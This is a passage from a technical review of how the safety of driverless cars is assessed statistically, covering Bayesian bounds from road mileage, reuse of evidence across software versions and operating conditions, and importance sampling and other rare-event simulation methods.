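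To bound the rate rather than test one threshold, the gambler divides her dollar among many values of λ₁ before the data arrive. The upper bound is the rate above which she would have at least $20. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. If the company had divided the dollar in advance according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 crashes per million miles, the time-uniform bound would be 0.045 per million, compared with 0.029 for a bound valid for only one look at the data. A mean of 0.2 would have raised the time-uniform bound only to 0.048. Both values are less than a quarter of the human benchmark of 0.21, so the conclusion that Waymo has a lower rate of serious crashes would hold however many times the data were checked along the way.

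## Adding prior evidence, expanding the fleet and updating its software

A developer usually knows something about a car before it reaches the road, from simulated driving, design reviews and tests of its emergency braking. The bounds computed so far ignore all of this. Bayes' theorem combines such knowledge with the driving record. For any claim about the car,

odds after the record = odds before the record × (chance of the record if the claim is true ÷ chance of the record if it is false)

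Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a car causes one death per 10 billion miles or one per 50 million. The car has a 99% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death at the lower rate, and a 13.5% chance at the higher rate. Driving that far without a death multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by 7.3, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

A real car could have any failure rate, so the engineer has to spread the probability over all possible rates. Few engineers can defend a complete distribution, so they usually choose a formula that makes the arithmetic easy. That formula can contain a strong assumption that is easy to miss. For example, an exponential distribution with a mean of 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile gives a 95% upper bound of 3.00/(n + 1 billion) after n miles without a death, so the prior has the same effect as a billion miles without a death. The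 bound is already 3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile before any driving, which is less than a third of the human death rate, and a million miles without a death would lower it by only 0.1%.

Priors that look neutral do not solve the problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares two of them on RAND's question of how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, reproduces RAND's 275 million miles almost exactly. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in regulatory guidance, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and requires only about 176 million. The difference of 99 million miles comes entirely from the choice of prior. That choice would matter little if the record contained hundreds of failures, but a safe fleet has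 few or none.

### Taking the worst prior that fits

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

Let P be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g, and let θ be the threshold to prove, which is higher than g. For a record without failures, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts the probability P exactly at g, the highest rate that the assessor's statement permits, and the remaining 1 − P just above θ. A car just above θ is too dangerous, yet of all the cars that are too dangerous it is the likeliest to produce a clean record. After n clean miles, Bayes'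 theorem gives

confidence = P e^(−gn) / [P e^(−gn) + (1 − P) e^(−θn)]

We set this equal to the required confidence C and solve for n:

n = ln[C(1 − P) / ((1 − C)P)] / (θ − g)

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the threshold is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer is 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer. The logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747, so the required distance is 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The table gives the results for other levels of prior confidence.

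| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the threshold | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A sceptical assessor therefore needs more miles than RAND's method requires, and a confident one needs none. Raising the assessor's prior confidence from 80% to 90% reduces the required driving by 75 million miles.

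The method's caution limits it in two ways. First, no amount of failure-free driving can support a bound below g, because the assessor has not specified how the probability P is distributed below g. Second, the worst prior depends on the quantity of interest. The prior that minimises confidence that the failure rate is below a threshold differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who swaps them gets an overly optimistic answer while believing it is cautious.

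### What could justify 90% prior confidence

The prior in this example is a much stronger claim than the conclusion. A fleet would have to drive 21 billion miles without a death to show from driving alone, with 90% confidence, that its fatality rate is one hundredth of the human rate. The evidence for the prior therefore has to come from something other than driving.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a safety subsystem separate from the machine-learned driving software. Its task is simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. P would start as the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long operation. Simulated driving without failures would then raise P.

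This is plausible for a self-moving crane in a factory. Bishop and colleagues accept that a monitor which detects a fixed obstacle and brakes could be simple enough to verify thoroughly. They don't expect the same of cars on public roads, where dangerous situations can be hard to detect and escape, and where a manufacturer can't make the monitor so cautious that passengers arrive late. A monitor's success rate also depends on which dangerous situations the main software gets into, so an assessor can't measure it once and apply the figure to another car.

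Even expensive systems that their builders verified with care have had serious faults. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Driverless cars have no population of long-serving, similarly verified predecessors whose success rate could be used. Zhao and colleagues say that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation. The figure of 69 million miles is therefore best read as conditional on justifying those beliefs, which no developer has yet done publicly.

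The condition could be much weaker, however. If the developer is 90% confident that its cars are ten times safer than the threshold, the formula gives 76 million miles. If it is 90% confident that they are twice as safe, the formula gives 137 million. Raising the goal from ten times safer to 100 times adds almost nothing to the saving, so an assessor would do better to defend 90% confidence in a modest goal than to aim for an extreme one.

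### Predicting the next stretch of operation

A company deciding whether to put another hundred cars on the road can use the probability that the fleet will complete its next stretch of driving without a mishap. Bishop and colleagues calculate this probability from a single piece of prior knowledge, the probability P that the driving system has no fault that could cause a mishap.

With probability 1 − P, there is such a fault. Let x be the chance that a car with this fault would have completed all of its past operation cleanly. If the future operation is k times as long as the past, the same faulty car would complete both with probability x^(k+1), since the mishap rate is constant. The probability of a clean future, given a clean past, is the chance of surviving both divided by the chance of surviving the past:

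[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that minimizes the result. Spreading the probability over several possible faults can't lower the result further, because the average of x^(k+1) is never below the (k+1)th power of the average of x.

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the minimum is 0.94, at x = 0.69. The worst case is a fault that the fleet had a 69% chance of avoiding so far but only an 11% chance of avoiding over past and future operation together. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably not appear in the coming period either.

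So a fleet with 10 million mishap-free miles and a 90% prior has at least a 94% chance of driving another 50 million miles without a mishap. The driving record alone would not support that conclusion, because its 95% upper bound on the mishap rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, which would mean an average of 15 mishaps in 50 million miles.

Bishop and colleagues call the longest future operation that still meets the required probability the confidence horizon. They calculate the prior needed for horizons of different lengths:

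| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation (k) | Prior needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | Prior needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The method is most useful over short horizons. An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance of a dangerous fault can still be 95% sure that the system will run without failure for a fifth as long as it already has, and that run will supply more evidence. Over a horizon 100 times as long as the past operation, the calculation gives little more confidence than the assessor already had that there was no dangerous fault.

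### How fleet growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of driving, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. If the number of cars is constant and k is 5, a year without a mishap covers the next five years. Suppose instead that a factory adds cars at a steady rate. Total mileage then grows with the square of the time t since production began, and the horizon h in calendar time satisfies

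(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

For k = 5, h is 1.45t, so one year without failures covers only about the next year and a half. The production rate cancels out, so a factory that makes ten cars a month has the same horizon as one that makes a thousand.

With faster growth, the horizon can stop lengthening as the clean record gets longer. If a fleet's total mileage doubles every year, it always takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, years to reach six times its current value, however long the clean record already is.

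Suddenly expanding the fleet shortens the horizon immediately. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a factory has produced vehicles at a constant rate for five years, and the horizon is 7.2 years. If production then quadruples, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes three more years without a mishap to recover. Another of their examples starts with five industrial vehicles in a two-year pilot. With k = 5, the pilot's 120 vehicle-months cover 600 more, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If the company then starts producing ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. If it instead makes three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

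A company can therefore decide how much warning time it needs, then work out how fast its fleet may grow. Bishop and colleagues sketch this for cars on public roads, where the developer has 80% confidence that accidents are no more frequent than one per 100 million kilometres. The developer wants a 90% chance of no mishap at each stage, which gives k = 3. One test car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no mishaps, the 13 vehicle-months driven so far cover another 39, which is 4.3 months of driving for nine cars.

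The 90% applies to each stage separately, given that the earlier stages had no mishaps. The chance of a mishap over the whole programme can be about 20%, which matches the developer's original level of doubt. A regulator who approves expansion one stage at a time should also consider this larger risk.

This use of the formula treats a very low accident rate as zero, which is reasonable only while the fleet is small. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, 100 vehicle-months add about 1% to the risk. A large fleet would add that much within days.

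### After the first mishap

A system with no relevant fault can't cause a mishap, so one mishap due to the driving system reduces P to zero. The worst-case prediction for any future operation then also falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early operation, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming if the target is one in 100 million.

Later it becomes unreasonable to expect no mishaps, because even a car that exactly meets a limit of one mishap per 100 million miles has a 50% chance of causing one within 70 million miles. The assessor will therefore eventually need a method that can account for mishaps.

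Conservative Bayesian inference can account for a death, but it then requires many more miles. By the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the requirement in the 90% example from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, compared with 435 million for the ordinary Poisson bound. The assessor has said that the rate is probably below g but not how far below. After a death, the worst prior therefore moves the probability P down to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, where a death would be most surprising. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. If it were one death per 10¹² miles instead, the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles. Because the choice of floor can change the requirement by hundreds of millions of miles after a death, the assessor should justify it in advance.

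Once a fleet has had many failures, prior beliefs matter little and the Poisson bounds are enough if the failure rate is stable. But developers rarely leave a car unchanged after a fatal accident. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that redesigning the car could make the fatality data obsolete. Bishop and colleagues add that with machine learning the failure rate may rise and fall from one repair to the next.

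### Carrying evidence from one software version to the next

Developers change their software often, even when there has been no accident. Suppose a company releases a new version every six weeks and its fleet drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's present pace. Each version drives about 23 million miles. If a version has no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile.

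For deaths, this bound is 12 times the human rate, so a company could not show from any single version's record that it is as safe as a human driver. Serious injuries are a more practical test. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and a version with no such crashes would have a bound of 0.13. With one such crash, the bound would be 0.205, still just below the benchmark. A company could therefore check every release against the benchmark for serious injuries, but for deaths it has to use evidence from earlier versions.

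The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use have not changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find this needlessly strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but seldom does, so the old record remains somewhat relevant, though it is hard to say how much. Arguments from an old system's record to a new system's reliability have a long history for mechanical systems, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, but software makes them more difficult.

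If the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, the assessor can add the miles of both, but any doubt means the new version must drive many more miles. Zhao and colleagues take an old version with 69 million clean miles, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers, and write φ for the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. With φ at 99%, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the stringent goal, but has only the weaker assurance that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

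In this calculation, more clean miles on the old version eventually reduce confidence in the new one. An excellent record makes it likely that the old version is superb and therefore hard to match. If overall confidence that the new version is no worse is 80%, the cases in which it is worse could all be ones in which the old version is superb, and under the worst prior they are.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be able to say that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure rate. More good evidence about the old version then never hurts. As its clean record grows without limit, and provided that φ is higher than the prior confidence in the goal g, the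 worst-case confidence in the new version approaches

φ e^(−gn) / [φ e^(−gn) + (1 − φ) e^(−θn)]

where n counts only the new version's own clean miles. This is the formula for a single version with φ in place of P. If the new version has not driven at all, the worst-case confidence in it can't exceed φ, even after an endless clean record of the old one. To reach 95% within its 23 million miles, a version needs φ of at least 93.7%.

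### Evidence that a new version is no worse

The result now depends on φ, and on whether φ applies to the particular pair of versions or to versions in general. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that differ in this respect.

The case for improvement is strongest when the new version adds a safeguard. If it is the old version plus an independent monitor that can stop the car, it should fail only in situations where the old version also failed. Its failure rate then can't be higher, whatever the old rate was, unless the monitor itself interferes with safe driving. Removing a known fault supports a similar but weaker argument, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Software written from scratch by a better process may be better on average, but this particular replacement could be unusually poor, or the old version unusually good. Evidence about averages therefore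 doesn't support a claim of unconditional improvement, and the paradox remains.

A retrained neural network probably counts as a replacement. Retraining can change the car's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault that prompted it, so nobody can assume that the new version fails only in situations where the old one failed.

The size of φ is also hard to establish. Salako and colleagues would base it on how often similar changes have made systems less safe in the past. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one release in 20 is harmful in this way, a company needs 59 consecutive releases with none harmful. At one release every six weeks, that takes almost seven years. The company would also have to know which releases were harmful, and a single release's record is far too short to show whether it increased the risk of death. In practice, a high φ has to come from tests before release,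 such as simulated driving and libraries of situations that earlier versions handled correctly.

Doubt also accumulates over a series of releases. If each release independently has a 99% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that this holds for all nine releases in a year is 91%. Miles from several years ago should therefore count for less than recent ones.

Some studies use a falling rate of disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the software, as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and safety drivers miss some real dangers. As the software improves, they may also pay less attention and take over less often, even when they should. A trend is also a poor guide to the latest release, since a bad update doesn't show up in the data until the next failure.

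### When the operating domain changes

The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same and its surroundings change. The results of Zhao and colleagues hold unchanged if "old city" and "new city" replace the two software versions. If a fleet has driven 69 million failure-free miles in the old city, and there is 99% confidence that the new city is no more dangerous, the fleet still has to drive 19 million miles in the new city.

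Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that goes from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. They want to show that it fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, including the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

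The weakest part of the argument is the 90% figure, although the exchange rate of eight to one may look harsh for the same car on the same streets. The fall from 14% to 9% makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't establish that figure, and the paper leaves a firmer derivation for later work. Summer may also bring hazards missing from the winter list, such as more cyclists. The argument doesn't work in reverse, since nobody would claim that winter is no worse than summer.

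When conditions get harder, an assessor can still compute a bound by assuming the worst about where the risk lies. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in snow, and moves to a city where snow accounts for 10% of driving. In the worst case, all the risk is in the snow. The bound on the death rate in snow is then 3.00 per 2.75 million miles, and the overall bound in the new city is a tenth of that, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, which is ten times the bound in the old city. In general, the bound grows by the largest factor by which any condition's share of driving increases. If the fleet has never driven in snow, its record gives no bound for a city where snow falls.

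This kind of drift can happen without any decision to move. Traffic changes with the seasons and with road works. Bishop and colleagues note that it also changes as the number of driverless cars grows, which they think may gradually make the roads safer. A company that logs the share of driving in each condition can recompute the bound whenever the mix shifts, but this works only if it tracks the conditions that affect the risk.

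### Pooling the fleet's data by driving condition

Splitting the record by condition also helps in assessing individual cars. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, observes that a fleet can meet its threshold on average while some cars that spend most of their time in difficult conditions do not. He proposes estimating the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet's data, because all the cars run the same software, and the mix of conditions from each car's own log. A car's overall rate is then the sum of the fleet's rates weighted by that car's mix.

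In one of his examples, five cars each drive 100 miles across five conditions. A single car has two accidents, in the two conditions where it drives most. His inputs give an expected accident rate of 2.2 per thousand miles for the car that rarely drives in those conditions and 3.4 for one that spends 64 of its 100 miles in them, although neither has had an accident. The estimate for the second of these cars would be 3.0 if it were based only on that car's own record. With the fleet's data, the manufacturer could warn or stop the cars at greatest risk instead of recalling the whole fleet.

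The numbers are invented and far too high for real cars. Popov looked for field data, but the American, British and German accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail. He also assumes that the accident rates in different conditions are unrelated, so a failure in heavy rain would not change the estimated rate for the same software in light rain. He gives each rate a convenient prior, which can dominate the answer where the fleet has driven little, as in snow, just as it did for the exponential distribution above. Popov considers his model superior to conservative Bayesian inference because it represents changing conditions explicitly. That is an advantage, but the priors still need to be justified, and a cautious assessor would want to know the worst case among them.

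Pooling also depends on what the cars record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets a planned manoeuvre go ahead or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by braking unnecessarily, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish between the two. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A more detailed log is hard to compile, because once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to simulate it, so their judgement of whether the braking was necessary depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

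## Estimating rare failures by simulation

Simulation lets a developer put a driving program through millions of scenarios before release without endangering anyone. In the simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, the developer draws scenarios from the scenario distribution, runs each one and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. If the failure probability is p and there are n runs, the relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of p, is

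√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The developer therefore needs to observe about 100 failures to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%. If that probability is 10⁻⁸ per run, this takes about 10¹⁰ runs.

Even crude simulations take considerable computing time. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, needed 19 hours on 500 processor cores for 44 million runs, each covering 400 metres of highway. At that speed, 10¹⁰ runs would take six months. They used simple models of cars, and a complete driving program with simulated cameras runs far more slowly. The developer would also have to repeat the runs for every release.

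Bounding a failure probability p takes fewer runs than estimating it. By the formula for clean records, 300 million runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁸. If p is about 10⁻⁸, far fewer runs will usually produce no failures and an estimate of zero. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that a large relative error becomes practically certain if the number of runs grows more slowly than 1/p as p shrinks.

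### Simulating dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator than on the road, then correcting for the change. As before, P(s) is the natural probability of scenario s, and f(s) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the failure probability is the sum of P(s)f(s) over all scenarios. For any other distribution q(s), we can multiply and divide each term by q(s):

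p = Σ P(s) f(s) = Σ q(s) × [P(s)/q(s)] × f(s)

The right-hand side is the average of W(s)f(s) when scenarios come from q, where the weight W(s) is P(s)/q(s). The developer therefore draws n scenarios from q and computes

estimate = (1/n) × Σ W(sᵢ) f(sᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased (its average over many repetitions equals p) as long as q(s) is above zero for every possible real-world scenario in which the car would fail.

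Suppose a car can crash only when the vehicle ahead brakes violently. Violent braking occurs on one trip in 100,000, and the car then crashes one time in 1,000, so the probability p of a crash on a given trip is 10⁻⁸. The developer makes violent braking occur on half of the simulated trips and gives each crash a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, to correct for this. In 200,000 runs, about 100 end in a crash, and the estimate is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 200,000 = 10⁻⁸. Its standard error is about 10%, and plain simulation would need 50,000 times as many runs to match that.

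The ideal sampler would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single run would give p exactly. Building this sampler requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method, for example, starts with a loose definition of danger and fits a sampler to the runs that meet it, then tightens the definition and refits until the sampler produces real failures.

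Long scenarios create a further difficulty, because the weight of a simulated trip is the product of the ratios P/q for thousands of decisions by other road users. Suppose each decision that the developer alters multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight, which determines the variance, grows by a factor of 1.25 per altered decision. It reaches about 2 after three such decisions and about five billion after 100. A developer who changes the behaviour of all the traffic all the time can therefore get a worse estimate than plain simulation would give.

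### Missing a failure mode

The main danger of importance sampling is that it can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose a car can fail in two ways. It runs into a braking vehicle with probability 10⁻⁶ per run, and it hits a cyclist coming out of a side street with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so its true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. The developer's search finds only the braking problem, and the resulting sampler makes half of all runs end in a braking crash. Each of these crashes has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate will usually be close to 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value.

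The 10,000 runs produce about 5,000 crashes. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value, yet the standard error computed from the data is only 1%. More runs would reduce that standard error but leave the estimate near 10⁻⁶.

If the sampler can never produce the cyclist crash, it violates the condition on q and the estimate is biased. But meeting the condition helps little if the sampler produces that crash only once in a billion runs. The crash would then have a weight of 9,000. If 100,000 developers each made 10,000 runs, on average one would see the crash and report a failure probability of 0.9, and the other 99,999 would report 10⁻⁶. The reports would average 10⁻⁵, the true probability, so the estimate is unbiased, but almost every developer would underestimate the risk tenfold.

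Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. They take a standard normal variable that causes a failure when it is very high or very low, and they centre the sampler on the high region. The estimate settles near the probability of the high region alone, while the computed error stays small. With failure regions above 4.75 and below −4.29, the two regions have roughly the probabilities in the example above, and the sampler would reach the low region about once in 10¹⁹ runs.

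They also tested standard methods on a problem with two failure regions and a known answer. When the cross-entropy method sampled from a single bell curve, it found only one region and its estimate was about 50% too low, though its estimated relative error was mostly below 5%. It did well with two bell curves, but a developer who doesn't know how many failure modes a car has can't confidently choose how many curves to use.

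Samplers that spread more widely are less likely to miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. A light-tailed sampler, which rarely samples far from the failures already found, missed that region and gave a biased estimate. A heavy-tailed version reached the true failure regions in fewer rounds. Heavy-tailed samplers can still miss a region, especially in traffic with thousands of variables.

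### Reaching a crash in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids weights altogether. The developer chooses a danger score, such as how close the car comes to another vehicle, and a series of rising thresholds γ₁ to γ_K, with a crash as the last. The probability of a crash is then a product of much larger probabilities:

p = P(score > γ₁) × P(score > γ₂ | score > γ₁) × … × P(score > γ_K | score > γ_K₋₁)

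Eight factors of one tenth, for example, give 10⁻⁸. To estimate the factors, the developer simulates a batch of scenarios, keeps the most dangerous tenth and sets γ₁ at the lowest score among those. The developer then refills the batch with copies of the surviving scenarios, makes small random changes to the copies, such as a slightly later lane change by another car, and rejects any change that takes the score below γ₁. A further acceptance rule, Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the remaining scenarios in their natural proportions. The most dangerous tenth of the new batch sets γ₂, and the process repeats until crashes appear.

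If the n scenarios at each level were independent, each factor would add 9/n to the estimate's relative variance, for a total of 72/n over eight factors. A 10% error would then require 7,200 scenarios per level, or 57,600 in all, instead of 10¹⁰.

The copies are not independent, because each resembles the scenario it came from. Arief and colleagues report proofs that splitting is unbiased and that it would be nearly optimal if every level could draw fresh scenarios, but they know of no efficiency proof that also covers copying and altering scenarios. On their problem with two failure regions, splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

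The estimate depends heavily on the danger score. If a car's camera fails to detect a cyclist, the scenario may score as harmless until just before the crash. The developer would then probably discard it at the first threshold, and the later batches would include no scenarios derived from the most serious failure mode. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling to handle systems with several failure modes, but the developer still has to decide what counts as getting closer to failure.

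### Changing a few manoeuvres in ordinary traffic

In 2021, Feng and colleagues showed how to apply importance sampling to continuous driving without producing extreme weights. Most crashes involve one or two vehicles over a short period, so the team changed the behaviour of at most one nearby vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. All other traffic behaved naturally.

The simulation's natural traffic was based on recordings of drivers in Michigan. The recordings came from two research programmes and were limited to highway driving on dry roads in daylight, at speeds of 20 to 40 metres per second. They contained 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. For each traffic situation, the researchers counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. Simulated vehicles then took actions with the same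 frequencies. In 20,000 kilometres of simulation, speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings.

To decide when to intervene, Feng and colleagues calculated the criticality of each possible manoeuvre, which is its natural probability multiplied by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. Since a tester usually doesn't know how the car will respond, they estimated that chance with standard models of human driving. They then drew the next manoeuvre of the vehicle with the highest criticality from a mixture of the natural distribution and one that favoured dangerous manoeuvres. They altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car.

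The researchers tested two simulated cars, one that followed conventional driving rules and one they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They aimed for a 90% confidence interval that extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate. Plain simulation reaches that precision after roughly 30 crashes.

| Car under test | Miles per crash in natural traffic | Runs needed, plain simulation | Runs needed, altered traffic | Speed-up |
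|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The speed-up was larger for the trained car, which resembled the assumed driving models less. That suggests the models don't have to match the car closely. The weighted rates of five types of crash also agreed with plain simulation to within the 30% precision. This check was possible because both cars crashed often enough for plain simulation to measure the true rates. For a car 100 times safer, the developer would have to trust the method without this check.

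### Dense reinforcement learning

In 2021 the researchers still used hand-written rules to choose the dangerous manoeuvres. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when other vehicles should behave dangerously, and with what probability.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this sort of task because nearly all the training data came from uneventful driving, a problem He and colleagues call the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uncritical moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In a demonstration where the aim was simply to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on the full data made no progress.

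For the rate estimates, the reward penalised crashes with large weights, because large weights increase the variance. When the network used its own current strategy to collect training data, the apparent crash rate rose during training but the final estimate was too low, the same error as in the missed cyclist example. The researchers avoided this by collecting the data with a fixed strategy that kept exploring throughout.

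| Test | Runs needed, plain simulation | Runs needed, trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 10⁵ times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 10⁵ times |

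On the test tracks, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving program Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The headline claim of a speed-up of up to 100,000 times comes from these tests. Their results are the hardest to verify, because no one can drive 25 million test runs on a track, so the figures for plain testing there must have been calculated. For the highway simulation, Feng and colleagues completed 234 million plain runs and found the same crash rate as with the trained traffic, within the precision of the test.

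Both studies estimate how often a car crashes in the modelled traffic, which may differ from real traffic. The 2023 study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but left factors such as weather and road works for future work.

### Work since 2025

Later research has made the traffic models more realistic and turned the method into a standard test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a "driving intelligence test" that estimates a car's crash rate in the same kind of altered traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) builds that traffic into a simulator, so developers can estimate crashes per mile instead of only counting the prepared scenarios a car passes.

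Recordings of ordinary driving contain so few crashes that simulated traffic based on them may produce crashes at the wrong rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore makes simulated drivers commit human errors, and sets the probability of each error so that the frequencies of crash types match real statistics as closely as possible. The calculation assumes that doubling an error's frequency doubles the number of crashes it causes, which is reasonable for isolated errors but less so when a crash requires two errors at once.

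Other researchers use generative models to produce failures directly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to generate sensor errors that cause a car to crash. In one of four traffic scenarios, 21% of the model's samples led to a collision, while none from the cross-entropy method did. The model's samples covered about 80% of the failures that plain simulation had found in that scenario, and the failures it missed involved rare and unusual movements. This coverage is good for finding faults to repair, but an estimate of the failure rate would still have to account for the failures the model missed.

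*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two of these searches to a commercial autonomous trucking system. Both found failures, while plain simulation had found none. The researchers then grouped similar failures with principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in data, and traced the groups to specific flaws in the truck's perception software.

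Kodiak, an American developer of driverless trucks, breaks risk down into how often a truck meets a type of scenario, how likely a collision is in that scenario and how severe the collision would be, according to Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* (2026). A search tool feeds realistic errors into the truck's software in simulation and adjusts them to make a collision more likely. Using this tool, Kodiak found, for instance, that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles.

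Kodiak estimates that this scenario would occur once in tens of thousands of miles of real driving. Finding such a rare event in minutes is impressive, but fatal crashes on American roads are still thousands of times rarer. A sum over known scenarios also leaves out any failure mode that the search missed. Smith writes that missing evidence counts against the truck in the company's calculation, as it should. How much it counts depends on the prior, but outsiders can't judge the result because the company's account gives neither the prior nor a collision rate.

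### Upper bounds that allow for missed failures

One precaution is to draw part of the sample from natural traffic. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls this a defensive mixture in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. If 90% of the runs come from the targeted sampler and 10% from the natural distribution, every scenario is at least a tenth as likely in the simulator as in reality, so no weight can exceed 10.

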